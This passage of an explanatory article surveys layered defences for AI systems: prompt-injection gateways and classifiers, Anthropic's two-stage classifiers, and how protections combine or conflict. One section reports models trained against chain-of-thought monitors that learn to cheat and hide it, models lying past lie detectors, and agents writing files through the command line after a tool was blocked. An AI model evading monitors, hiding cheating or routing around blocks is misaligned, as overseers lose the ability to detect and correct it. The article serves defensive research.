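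Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.92 on the forwarded prompts. It changed 16 decisions when it replaced the arbitrator and 1,015 when it ran in the earlier tier, which scores every text. There it raised the share of attacks stopped from 80.7% to 81.3% and lowered false alarms from 4.2% to 3.7%. On the separate set of prompts, the share of attacks stopped rose from 31% to 45%. The earlier tier has more influence because its score helps decide which texts the gateway blocks, allows or forwards.

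Putting Prompt Guard 2 in both places lowered the share of attacks stopped to 75.9%, which was worse than leaving the gateway alone. The earlier tier's new scores satisfied a release rule that had never applied before, so "harmless" verdicts released 735 more prompts, nearly all of them attacks. Changing one layer can therefore change how many cases another layer can release. A stage that can't stop any additional attacks can also still do damage by releasing attacks that would otherwise be blocked.

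On the separate set, Prompt Guard 2 alone stopped 78% of attacks and blocked 17% of harmless prompts, while the whole BARBICAN gateway stopped 31% and blocked 18%. A company facing attacks like these would have done better to replace the gateway with Prompt Guard 2 than to improve the gateway's arbitrator.

### When the forwarded cases are mixed

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated a simpler stack of public classifiers to find out when a routed stage does matter. Prompt Guard 2 scores every prompt, blocks those with high scores, allows those with low scores and forwards the rest to Llama Guard 3. It forwarded 3,541 of the 25,000 prompts, of which 48% were attacks. Under a release rule much less strict than BARBICAN's, 2,009 of the forwarded prompts were releasable.

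| Releasable prompts | Llama Guard 3 right | Llama Guard 3 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **778 attacks** | 620 blocked | 158 released |
| **1,231 harmless** | 1,130 released | 101 blocked |

Llama Guard 3 classified 1,750 of these prompts correctly. Labeling every prompt an attack would have been correct for 778 of them, and labeling every prompt harmless would have been correct for 1,231. The classifier therefore made 519 more correct decisions than labeling every prompt harmless, two thirds of the 778 more that a perfect classifier would have made.

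The share of attacks among the forwarded cases also determines how good a classifier has to be. Suppose every forwarded case is releasable, a share a of them are attacks, and the classifier misses a share m of the attacks and raises a false alarm on a share f of the harmless cases. Compared with blocking everything, it gains the harmless cases it releases and loses the attacks it misses, so it is an improvement only if

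(1 − a) × (1 − f) > a × m

If half of the forwarded cases are attacks, a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases makes fewer errors than blocking everything as long as it misses fewer than 95% of the attacks. If 96.8% are attacks, as in BARBICAN, it has to miss fewer than about 3% of them, which is demanding for cases that the earlier tiers could not classify confidently.

The simulation had a similar result when Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş varied which prompts it forwarded. Llama Guard 3 fell behind the better fixed verdict once attacks made up more than 74% to 88% of the forwarded prompts, depending on the release rule. This happened because they had chosen its threshold for general traffic. Choosing a new threshold for each group of forwarded prompts removed the loss, but there was still a limit on how much a classifier could add. When at least 97% of the forwarded prompts were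 attacks, no classifier could have added more than 80 correct decisions per 3,000 prompts. ProtectAI v2, another public classifier, added 31 to 52.

A stage may also add less than the forwarded cases allow. On the separate set of prompts, Llama Guard 3 was barely better than guessing on the forwarded cases (an AUC of 0.56), and releasing every releasable prompt would have produced 11 more correct decisions. An early position is not always an advantage either. When ProtectAI v2 replaced Prompt Guard 2 as the first classifier, the stack stopped 94% of attacks in the main test, up from 91%, but only 63% on the separate set, down from 94%.

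### Checks that few developers run

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also surveyed 19 layered defences against prompt injection, including an earlier gateway of their own and Yang's AgentTrust. Sixteen measured what each layer contributes by removing or isolating layers. Seven forwarded only some cases to a later stage. None reported what share of the forwarded cases were attacks, and only one explained what happened to a stage's cases when that stage was removed. Five tried another model in one of their stages, but none tried replacing a stage's model with a fixed verdict. The survey is not a systematic review, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

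In SafeHarness, one of the 19, a language model's verdict can't affect whether the stack flags a text. The model examines a text only if a written pattern has matched it, and that match is already enough for the stack to flag it. The model may still be useful because it also rewrites the text for the AI agent, but the survey didn't test the rewriting.

A developer can find such stages with two test runs, one normal and one in which every verdict is "harmless". The second run shows which cases are releasable. Fixing every verdict to "attack" needs no run, because the stack would then block every forwarded case. The developer then checks whether the real stage does significantly better than both fixed verdicts and, if enough harmless cases are releasable, better than random verdicts.

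To test this procedure, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş planted faults in 42 versions of the simulated stack. When the fault was a release rule that never released anything, the procedure found it in all 42. Comparing the stack's accuracy before and after the fault found it in 20, and monitoring the classifier's AUC never found it because the classifier was unchanged. Monitoring the AUC worked better when the fault was in the classifier. For example, it detected reversed scores in 36 versions, compared with 31 for the fixed verdicts. Developers would do well to use both methods.

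BARBICAN's history shows how a stage can lose its influence even when nobody changes it. In older versions, the gateway's memory of known attacks contained entries from the test set. The gateway in those versions forwarded 18,830 prompts, 60% of them attacks, and 3,309 of the releasable ones were harmless. When the fault in the arbitrator's input first appeared, the false alarm rate rose from 43% to 65%. Cleaning the memory cut the rate to 4% and left no releasable harmless prompts, so the overall results no longer revealed the fault. These runs all used the final version's classifier because the older model files no longer existed.

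### An earlier gateway and its false alarms

The group's earlier gateway had a less accurate first layer, which left later stages more to do. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) used a test set of 3,479 attacks and 1,521 harmless texts. A text counted as flagged if the gateway either blocked it or sent it to a person.

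| | Attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Written rules** | 2,906 (83.5%) | 801 (52.7%) |
| **Cleared by later stages** | 77 | 750 |
| **Added by later stages** | 468 | 127 |
| **Whole gateway** | 3,297 (94.8%) | 178 (11.7%) |

By these totals, the later stages mostly cleared the rules' false alarms and caught some extra attacks. But the totals depend heavily on how the group built its test set. About two thirds of the texts consisted of another text inside a fixed wrapper, such as a made-up record of a tool call. The rules flagged all 747 harmless wrapped texts, and the later stages cleared 723 of them.

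The later stages had the opposite effect on harmless texts without a wrapper, nearly tripling the false alarms. The rules flagged 54 of these 774 texts, and the whole gateway flagged 154. Among attacks that appeared in the test set both with and without a wrapper, the rules caught 44% of the unwrapped versions and the whole gateway caught 86%, so the later stages worked mainly as detectors on plain text.

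The audit also found that the group's earlier test of the rules alone had mistakenly used a different set of rules from the one inside the gateway. The gateway caught 1,173 more attacks than those rules did, but it is impossible to tell how many of the additional catches came from the later stages.

The last stage, the language model Llama 3, reviewed 1,628 doubtful texts at about 2.5 seconds each. It judged 90 of them not malicious, but another rule in the gateway prevented it from releasing any, so the model didn't change which texts the gateway flagged. Releasing those 90 texts would have removed 57 false alarms and let 33 more attacks through.

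The model did save people work. The gateway used its verdicts to block 1,492 texts that would otherwise have gone to a person, and 1,443 of them were attacks. This cut the share of traffic waiting for human review from 68.5% to 38.6%. The stage removed almost half of the review queue, even though it contributed nothing by another count. As with the judges Yang tested, its measured contribution depends on how a company counts cases sent to people.

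### A second stage that lets the first flag more

Most traffic to a commercial chatbot is harmless, so a second stage there has plenty of false alarms to clear. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that guards Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage uses little compute, checks every exchange and forwards the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* compares this to passing a request up to a manager instead of refusing it. The first stage can therefore flag freely, as OpenAI's probes do.

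*Constitutional Classifiers++* covers two such systems, and their figures are easy to mix up. For example, its ICLR abstract gives the refusal rate of the earlier system.

| | Earlier system | Final system |
|---|---|---|
| **First stage** | Small classifier | Probe of the model's internal activity |
| **Traffic forwarded** | About 10% | About 5.5% |
| **Traffic refused** | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| **Serious weaknesses that testers found** | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |
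| **Cost compared with one large classifier on all traffic** | 5.4 times lower | About 40 times lower |

If the first stage had refused everything it flagged, the system would have refused about one exchange in 18. The second stage cleared about 99% of those exchanges, which left one refusal in 2,000 exchanges. It has a large influence because most of the cases it receives are harmless and it is allowed to release them. BARBICAN's arbitrator lacked these conditions and had no influence. The second stage doesn't decide entirely on its own, though, because the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The classifier's score therefore has to be about 1.2 points lower to offset each one-point rise in the probe's score.

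Some of the reported improvements are less certain than they look. Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from the 0.38% it published for its first system. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the fall about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the earlier two-stage system did. At the earlier system's rate, testers would have found 1.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence that security improved. The reduction in compute is more convincing, although a newer model for the large classifier had already cut its compute to a third before routing reduced it further.

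Cunningham and colleagues also found that the large classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with a smaller classifier's. Pairing the large classifier with the probe stopped more attacks than pairing it with the smaller classifier. This fits Yang's finding that a different kind of layer adds more than a second layer of the same kind.

### What clearing false alarms costs

Whenever a second stage can release cases, it will sometimes release harmful ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature that lets the company's coding agent act without asking the user to approve each step. A fast filter checks the agent's actions, and a second stage examines the ones it flags. The weblog mbgsec (2026) reproduces Anthropic's test results:

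| | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms on 10,000 real actions** | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| **Misses among 52 real cases of the agent overstepping** | 6.6% | 17% |
| **Misses among 1,000 invented attempts to leak data** | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and roughly tripled the misses. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common harmful actions are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Let h be the share of actions that are harmful and w the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. By the figures for real cases, the second stage cuts false alarms by 8.1 percentage points and adds 10.4 points of misses, so it is worth having if

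(1 − h) × 8.1 > h × 10.4 × w

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the second stage is worth using as long as fewer than about 0.8% of actions are harmful. The limit is about 2% with the figures for invented attempts. Both estimates are rough, and the first is based on only about nine misses.

The limit min(H, K) also counts every correct decision equally. In ordinary chatbot traffic K is tiny, so by that count a second stage that released everything would be almost as good as a perfect one, even though it would let through every request for help with a nerve agent.

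## Can adding a layer make a stack worse?

An extra layer can let more harm through if it can clear what an earlier layer flagged, as happened with Claude Code's auto mode. Under simple conditions, though, an extra layer provably can't do this, so at least one of those conditions has to fail in a real stack before a new layer does damage.

### When an extra layer can't hurt

Suppose each layer blocks a fixed set of attacks, and the stack blocks an attack if any layer does. Adding a layer then never lets more harm through, because every attack that failed before still fails. A stack with this property is called monotonic. The new layer's added value is the number of attacks it blocks that the existing layers don't, which can be zero but never negative.

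The added value also shrinks or stays the same as the stack grows. If the company adds other layers first, the stack blocks a larger set that contains all of S. Any attack outside the larger set is also outside S, so the new layer can't catch more than it would have before. Mathematicians call this form of diminishing returns submodularity. In the earlier example, layer B prevents 80 attacks alone and eight behind A.

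A solo test therefore sets an upper limit on how many attacks a layer can prevent in a stack. A layer that alone stops three attacks in 100 can't prevent more than three in any stack, so a company can reject it without testing combinations.

Both results hold on average for AI judges, whose verdicts on the same case may vary from run to run. If the layers decide separately and pass a particular attack with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the attack gets through with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. A new layer multiplies this by its own pass probability p, which is at most 1. It therefore reduces that probability by p₁ × … × pₙ × (1 − p), an amount that shrinks as the other layers improve.

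Placing a layer behind another can raise the share of attacks it stops, even if the number it prevents doesn't increase. Suppose users type 50 of 100 attacks and hide the other 50 in documents. One layer stops all the typed attacks and another stops all the hidden ones. The document layer prevents 50 attacks with or without the other layer. Alone, it stops half of the attacks that reach it. Behind the other layer, it stops all of them, because only the hidden attacks are left.

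The proof needs five assumptions:

- A layer gives the same verdict on a case whatever other layers are present.
- One layer's objection blocks a case, and no other layer can release it.
- The same attacks arrive whatever layers the company adds.
- The new layer causes no harm of its own, unlike an extra aircraft engine, which can explode.
- A layer's block prevents the harm without help from another layer.

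The first assumption fails for human reviewers, who miss a larger share of harmful cases when an earlier filter has made those cases rare. It also fails when companies retune one layer to accommodate another.

### A fixed budget for false alarms

A company may fix the total rate of false alarms because reviewers can read only so many alarms and customers tolerate only so many refusals. Under the veto rule, this total is nearly the sum of the layers' individual rates, so the existing layers must produce fewer false alarms to make room for a new one.

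Suppose the budget is 2% of harmless requests, and layer A catches 90% of attacks when it uses all of it. The company adds layer B and gives each layer half. To stay within 1%, A has to flag less, and it now catches only 80%. B is weak and catches 10%. If the two miss attacks independently, the stack catches

1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 82%

Successful attacks rise from 10 to 18 in 100, although both layers work as designed and B catches some attacks that A misses. B would have to be much better to make up for what A lost:

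| B catches on half the budget | Stack catches |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 96% |

If loosening A raises its miss rate from m to m′, adding B is worthwhile only if B catches more than 1 − m/m′ of the attacks that the loosened A misses. Here that is 1 − 10/20, or half. If the layers tend to miss the same attacks, B must catch well over half of all attacks when tested alone to reach that threshold.

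The loss is avoidable in principle. A company that can divide the budget as it likes could give B none of it, so having B available never lowers the best detection the company could reach. The loss comes from splitting the budget by habit, or from buying a filter whose threshold the company can't change. A company can also avoid the loss by combining the layers' scores and setting one threshold for the total, as Anthropic does with its probe and its large classifier. A weak layer can then have a small weight.

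Testing layers separately may also understate how much of the budget a stack will use. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack refused 23 harmless requests that no layer had refused alone.

### Layers that must agree or can overrule

If every layer has to flag a case before the stack blocks it, adding a layer can only reduce the number of cases blocked. Layers A and B from the first example stop 72 attacks in 100 under this rule, while A alone stops 90. Adding layers can also reduce the number of attacks caught under a majority vote. If a layer that catches 90% joins two independent layers that each catch 60%, and two of the three must agree, the three together catch about 79%.

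A later layer that can clear an earlier layer's flags can also make a stack stop fewer attacks, because the stack then blocks only what both layers flag. For this reason, putting a stronger classifier in two positions made the BARBICAN gateway stop fewer attacks.

A layer that can only clear an earlier layer's flags can still improve detection by letting the earlier layer flag more, as in Anthropic's two-stage system. Suppose layer A catches 85% of attacks when it flags 0.5% of harmless requests, and 97% when it flags 10%. At the 10% setting, layer B checks A's flags, clears 95% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 3% of the attacks. The stack then catches about 94% of attacks (97% × 97%) and flags 0.5% of harmless requests.

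Whether B helped depends on what the company holds constant. With A's threshold fixed at the higher setting, B lowered detection from 97% to 94%. With the false alarm rate fixed, B raised detection from 85% to 94%. The veto rule gave the opposite pattern, with a weak B raising detection at fixed thresholds and lowering it at a fixed false alarm rate. A figure for a layer's contribution is hard to interpret without knowing whether the thresholds or the false alarm rate stayed the same.

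### Protections that undo one another

The layers discussed so far interfere only through thresholds and rules for combining verdicts. Protections that developers build into a model during training can interfere more directly, because they all change the same model. For *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) trained more than 1,000 image classifiers to find out which pairs of protections conflict.

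Two of the protections help owners prove theft. With a watermark, the owner trains the model to give arbitrary labels to 100 out-of-place images, then checks whether a suspect model gives the same labels. With "radioactive data", the owner makes imperceptible changes to some training images, which leave a measurable trace in any model trained on them.

The other two protections guard against different dangers. Differentially private training limits how much the model can learn from any single example and adds noise, so that outsiders can infer little about one person's data. Adversarial training trains the model on images altered to fool it, so that such images fool it less often.

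| Combination | Measure | Alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Watermark and private training** | Watermark images given the owner's labels | 97–99% | 12–36% |
| **Radioactive data and adversarial training** | Strength of the trace (0.01 or more counts as working) | 0.19–0.28 | 0–0.003 |
| **Radioactive data and private training** | Strength of the trace | 0.19–0.28 | 0.09–0.19 |
| **Watermark and adversarial training** | Altered images classified correctly | 69–95% | 51–88% |

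The ranges cover three sets of images. The watermark failed under private training because it requires the model to memorise 100 unusual examples, which private training is designed to prevent. Adversarial training removed the radioactive trace because that trace consists of changes much like those adversarial training makes to every image. In the last row, the watermark survived but the model became easier to fool.

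Another ownership check, which tests how a suspect model behaves on the owner's training data, did not conflict with either kind of training. However, it can lead to a false accusation against a developer whose training data only resembles the owner's.

Szyller and Asokan also looked for ways to avoid the conflicts, but weakening either protection didn't produce a good compromise. Exempting the watermark images from private training brought the watermark back to 97% and 99% on two sets of images and 67% on the third, but it was unclear whether the model still counted as private. The same approach made no meaningful difference to the conflicts with adversarial training.

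Companies would like to predict such conflicts without training a thousand models. *SoK*, a survey by Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), proposes that most side effects come from two causes: overfitting, which means doing much better on training data than on new data, and memorising individual examples. The survey lists what each defence changes in a model and what each attack exploits, then looks for matches. For example, adversarial training, a defence against altered images, makes a model's answers on its training data easier to tell apart from its answers on other data. This makes it easier for an attacker to find out whether somebody's medical record was in the training data. Duddu and colleagues used the method to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and their experiments confirmed both.

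*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) offers a simpler rule for defences applied at different stages of building a model. They conflict if the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, some watermarks work like an attacker's poisoned training data, so a later defence against poisoning can remove them.

These results mostly concern classifiers, so they don't show how often the safeguards around a chatbot conflict. Even for classifiers, *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for testing defences together, reports that a comprehensive evaluation of the factors behind these interactions is still missing. The rule about weaknesses probably applies to chatbots too. For example, some kinds of training discourage a model from writing down what it is about to do, which can undermine a monitor that reads the model's reasoning.

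### Training a model against its monitor

A monitor that only watches a model leaves the model unchanged. If developers also use the monitor's verdicts in training, they reward the model for whatever the monitor doesn't flag. The model can earn that reward by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way the monitor misses.

Baker and colleagues (2025) tried this with a monitor that read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. They penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat on the task. The reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor, according to the summary in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025). *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites four later studies that also found monitors becoming less useful under such pressure.

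Training a model to evade a monitor can make the monitor nearly useless. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a small model to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor. They then picked a version that often cheated and hid it. This version cheated in 86.3% of its solutions. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating solutions and 2.9% of the others, so it was slightly more likely to flag a solution that didn't cheat. A company that watched only the number of alarms would have seen very few and might have concluded that the model was behaving well.

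Evasion isn't inevitable, as Cundy and Gleave showed with a lie detector based on a model's internal activity. They used the detector to help label training examples, scoring an undetected lie 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average score for a lie is

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is more than the 1 point for the truth only if t is below a third. A model that couldn't tell which lies would get through should therefore stop lying once the detector catches more than a third of them. But when the model was trained by trying out its own answers and learning from their scores, it still lied in more than 85% of answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, because it had learned which lies the detector misses.

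Three changes made the model more honest:

- **A better detector.** With a catch rate of 95%, the trained model lied in only 8% of answers.
- **Less room to experiment.** A method that learns from fixed pairs of answers kept lying below 25% at realistic catch rates.
- **A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model.** With a catch rate of about 70%, a large enough penalty brought lying close to zero.

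The models were small and already trained to be honest, so the thresholds may differ for larger ones. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the monitor used during training. The detector still gave many of the lies it missed higher scores than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but raised more false alarms.

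A model's reasoning can also become less informative when nobody trains against a monitor. Yan and Hewitt gave models a faulty reward, for example by asking for an answer below a word limit and rewarding answers that exceeded it. The models learned to exceed the limit, sometimes threefold, while their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Across three models and three tasks, the monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that training a model to reason in a particular persona, which might seem harmless, also reduced how much it disclosed. Keeping a monitor's verdicts out of training is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will keep working.

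Developers also break the precaution by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, graded the models' reasoning against company policy. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure would cause a loss. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident raised. Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises them partly because a model with misleading reasoning could pass the habit on to later models that learn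 from it.

Anwar and colleagues tried to repair the damage with training that uses no monitor. For each question, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an answer. Each piece earns a higher reward the more it helps to predict its own answer:

reward = [log P(answer given its own reasoning) − log (average P(answer given each piece of reasoning))] ÷ answer length

The model gets no reward for reasoning that would fit any answer. It could otherwise raise its reward by inventing a private code, so a penalty discourages it from changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning.

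| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Solutions that cheat** | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| **Cheating that the monitor catches** | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| **Other solutions wrongly flagged** | 2.9% | 3.9% |

By these figures, undetected cheating fell from about 85 to about 17 solutions in 100. Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less. A cheating rate of 26.6% would have brought the figure down to 26 even if the monitor had performed as before. Yan and Hewitt had some success with a different remedy. They had an AI work out what the faulty reward was encouraging and add that description to the training prompts, and the models then mentioned the real goal in their reasoning more often.

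### Layers that are worth more together

Some layers prevent no harm alone, such as an alarm that nobody answers or a response team that never hears about an attack. Suppose the alarm catches 80% of attacks in time and the team stops 90% of those it hears about. Together they stop 72%. Each has a solo contribution of zero and a last-in contribution of 72 attacks in 100, because neither stops any attacks without the other. The last-in contributions add up to 144, twice what the pair prevents, whereas for the overlapping layers A and B they added up to only 26 of the 98 attacks prevented. Chemical engineers avoid this double counting by treating detection, decision and action as one layer.

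Labels that warn an AI agent about the source of a text work in a similar way. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) tested combinations of three agent programs and five language models against malicious messages from another agent. Of the 900 attempts in the main test, the model refused 50% and started on another 14% before stopping by itself. The agent program blocked 9% after the model complied, and the remaining 27% succeeded. Hermes, the agent program that did best overall, warned the model that such messages came from an untrusted source.

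Han then varied the labels on Hermes with one language model, using 20 runs for each condition:

| Where the malicious text came from | Attacks that succeeded without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Another agent** | 60% | 0% |
| **A tool the agent uses** | 95% | 0% |
| **The agent's memory of an earlier successful attack** | 35% | 0% |

A label can't block anything, so its solo contribution is zero. Its value comes from making the model's trained refusal work, so it wouldn't help a model that ignored labels. The effect is large, but Han chose this combination because it had shown the biggest gap between Hermes and the other programs. None of the 20 attacks succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 15%. All the runs were attacks, so they can't show whether the warnings make the model refuse legitimate requests.

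Layers can also stop more attacks together than the sum of what each stops alone. This can happen when attackers switch methods, which breaks the assumption that the same attacks arrive whatever the company does. In the example of typed and hidden attacks, each layer stopped 50 attacks in 100. If every attacker can use either method and switches when one fails, a single layer stops nobody, but both layers together stop everybody. Adding a layer still can't make the stack worse here, but returns increase instead of diminishing, so a tester who added the layers one at a time would see no benefit from the first.

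Han saw AI agents switch methods without an attacker's help. When an agent program refused to let the model write a file with one tool, the model often wrote it through the command line instead. Blocking one route may do little until the company blocks the others.

Models with downloadable weights have this problem too, because anyone can retrain them. Safety training often fails after a few hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents that might relate to biological weapons, about 8% to 9% of the total in the strictest version, before training models from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as with the safety training methods tested for comparison. The filtering caused no visible loss of other abilities.

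However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies in the prompt or through a search tool. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing of harmful material breaks down, helps against this but is easier to undo by retraining than filtering is. The two methods therefore cover different routes, and O'Brien and colleagues found them complementary. None of the methods they tested, including these two, withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the information. Combining the methods therefore protects better than either one alone against attackers who use a single route, but helps much less against attackers who use both.

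### Which conditions produce which interaction

| Condition | Effect of adding a layer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed verdicts, the same attacks, and one objection blocks** | Never lets more harm through, and the absolute gain shrinks or stays the same as layers accumulate | B stops 80 attacks alone and 8 behind A |
| **Fixed budget for false alarms** | Can lower detection if the new layer is weak | Detection falls from 90% to 82% |
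| **Layers must agree, or a later one can clear flags** | Lowers detection at fixed thresholds, but can raise it at a fixed false alarm rate | Detection falls from 97% to 94%, or rises from 85% to 94% |
| **One protection removes what another relies on** | Weakens or disables the other protection | Watermark with private training |
| **Developers train the model on a monitor's verdicts** | Can produce honesty or evasion, depending on the monitor's accuracy and the training method | Lie detectors with catch rates of 95% and below 70% |
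| **One layer needs another to have any effect** | Worth more together than apart | Alarm with response team, warning label with trained refusal |
| **Attackers can switch routes** | Worth little until the layers cover every route | Data filtering with circuit breaking |

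## How to divide credit among layers

A company needs a rule to divide credit for a stack's protection among its layers. Four measures are common.

### Four measures of the same two layers

In the running example, layers A and B together stop 98 attacks in 100. Layer A has a solo contribution of 90 and a last-in contribution of 18, and layer B has a solo contribution of 80 and a last-in contribution of 8.

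A layer's cumulative contribution is what it adds to the layers switched on before it. If A comes first, A contributes 90 and B contributes 8. If B comes first, B contributes 80 and A contributes 18. These contributions always add up to the stack's total, but they depend on an order that may be arbitrary.

The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over every order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for games in which players cooperate and then have to divide what they win. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the general definition. For a stack of n layers it is

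Shapley value of a layer = (extra attacks stopped when the layer joins those before it, summed over all n! orders) ÷ n!

Layer A stops 90 attacks when it is counted first and 18 more when it is counted after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 54. Layer B stops 80 when it is counted first and 8 more when it is counted after A, so its Shapley value is 44. The two values add up to 98, the number of attacks the layers stop together.

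Five layers can be arranged in 120 orders, but if the order doesn't change what a given set of layers stops, an analyst needs results for only 32 combinations, including the one with no layers.

The Shapley value is easier to compute when layers have fixed verdicts under the veto rule, because it then splits each stopped attack equally among the layers that would have stopped it. Only A stops 18 attacks, only B stops 8, and both stop 72. Each layer gets half of the 72, so A's credit is 18 + 36 = 54 and B's is 8 + 36 = 44.

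Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions, which Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, list. Applied to layers, they are:

- The values add up to the stack's total.
- Two layers that always add the same amount get the same value.
- A layer that never adds anything gets zero.
- If a tester divides the attacks into two groups, a layer's values for the two groups add up to its value for all of them.

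### A redundant layer with a high score

Now suppose that B still stops 80 attacks, but A stops all of those too. The pair then stops 90.

| Measure | A | B | Sum | A, if B is redundant | B, if redundant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Solo** | 90 | 80 | 170 | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| **Cumulative, A first** | 90 | 8 | 98 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| **Cumulative, B first** | 18 | 80 | 98 | 10 | 80 | 90 |
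| **Last-in** | 18 | 8 | 26 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Shapley** | 54 | 44 | 98 | 50 | 40 | 90 |

B's Shapley value is still 40, although the company could remove B without letting more attacks through. A's value has also fallen by 4, even though A hasn't changed.

Someone deciding whether to remove a layer needs its last-in contribution, which is zero for the redundant B. This figure is valid for only one removal at a time. If a company's only two filters are identical and stop the same 90 attacks, each has a last-in contribution of zero, but removing both would let all 90 through. After each removal, the company has to recalculate the figures for the remaining layers.

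A company deciding whether to buy a layer needs to know the layer's cumulative contribution, which is what it adds to the layers the company already has. If the company owns A, the new layer adds 8 in the original example and nothing in the redundant one. The solo figure of 80 is right only for a company with no other protection, but buyers tend to see it whatever they already own, because vendors usually test their products alone.

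The Shapley value suits a company that wants to divide credit for work already done. If two teams built A and B and the company wants to split a bonus between them, neither team should lose out because the other's filter ran first. B may be good work even if it is redundant. But a manager who read the 40 as the number of attacks B prevents would keep paying for a filter that prevents none.

### Interaction terms

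An interaction term measures how far the layers' solo contributions are from adding up. For two layers it is

attacks stopped by both − attacks stopped by A alone − attacks stopped by B alone

In the original example, the interaction is 98 − 90 − 80 = −72. Each layer's Shapley value is its solo contribution plus half of the interaction, so A gets 90 − 36 = 54 and B gets 80 − 36 = 44. The alarm and the response team stop nothing separately but 72 attacks in 100 together, so their interaction is +72 and each has a Shapley value of 36.

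An interaction of −72 might look like evidence that A and B share weaknesses, but their misses are independent. The term is negative because an attack that both layers would stop can be stopped only once. To test for shared weaknesses, an analyst can calculate the interaction on the logarithms of the miss rates:

log m_AB − log m_A − log m_B = log (m_AB / (m_A × m_B))

The fraction is the true joint miss rate divided by the product rule's prediction. If the layers are independent, the fraction is 2% / (10% × 20%) = 1, and its logarithm, the interaction in powers of ten, is 0. If B is redundant, the joint miss rate is 10%, so the fraction is 5 and the interaction in powers of ten is 0.70. Between these two cases, the interaction in attacks stopped changes only from −72 to −80.

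Using logarithms also makes all four measures of credit agree when layers are independent. A cuts successful attacks by a factor of 10 and B by a factor of 5, regardless of their order, so in powers of ten A contributes 1 and B contributes 0.70. However, converting a contribution of 0.70 into a number of prevented attacks requires knowing the rest of the stack. The calculation also fails if no attack gets past the stack, because zero has no logarithm.

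Larger stacks have interactions between three or more layers as well. For three layers, the three-way term is

all three − (the three pairs added up) + (the three solo contributions added up)

Chen's two stacks show why the three-way term matters. In both stacks, each layer stops 50 attacks in 100 and each pair stops 75, so measuring pairs cannot distinguish the stacks. All three layers together stop 75 in stack X and 100 in stack Y, so the three-way term is 75 − 225 + 150 = 0 for X and 100 − 225 + 150 = 25 for Y. It would be 12.5 if the layers were independent. A stack of five layers has 26 interaction terms, which is too many for most companies to interpret, though the largest few may be worth knowing.

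### Diseases with several causes

Epidemiologists faced the same problem when they tried to divide cases of a disease among its causes. An attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred if nobody had been exposed to a risk factor. Removing a risk factor corresponds to adding a layer, since both prevent some of the harm.

*Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) cites a study of astrocytoma, a brain tumour, in children. The population attributable fraction was 55.8% for birthweight and 52.1% for processed meat eaten by the mother, which add up to 107.9%, but it was 79.1% for the two factors together. The separate fractions overlap because removing either factor could have prevented some of the same tumours, just as either layer could have stopped the same 72 attacks.

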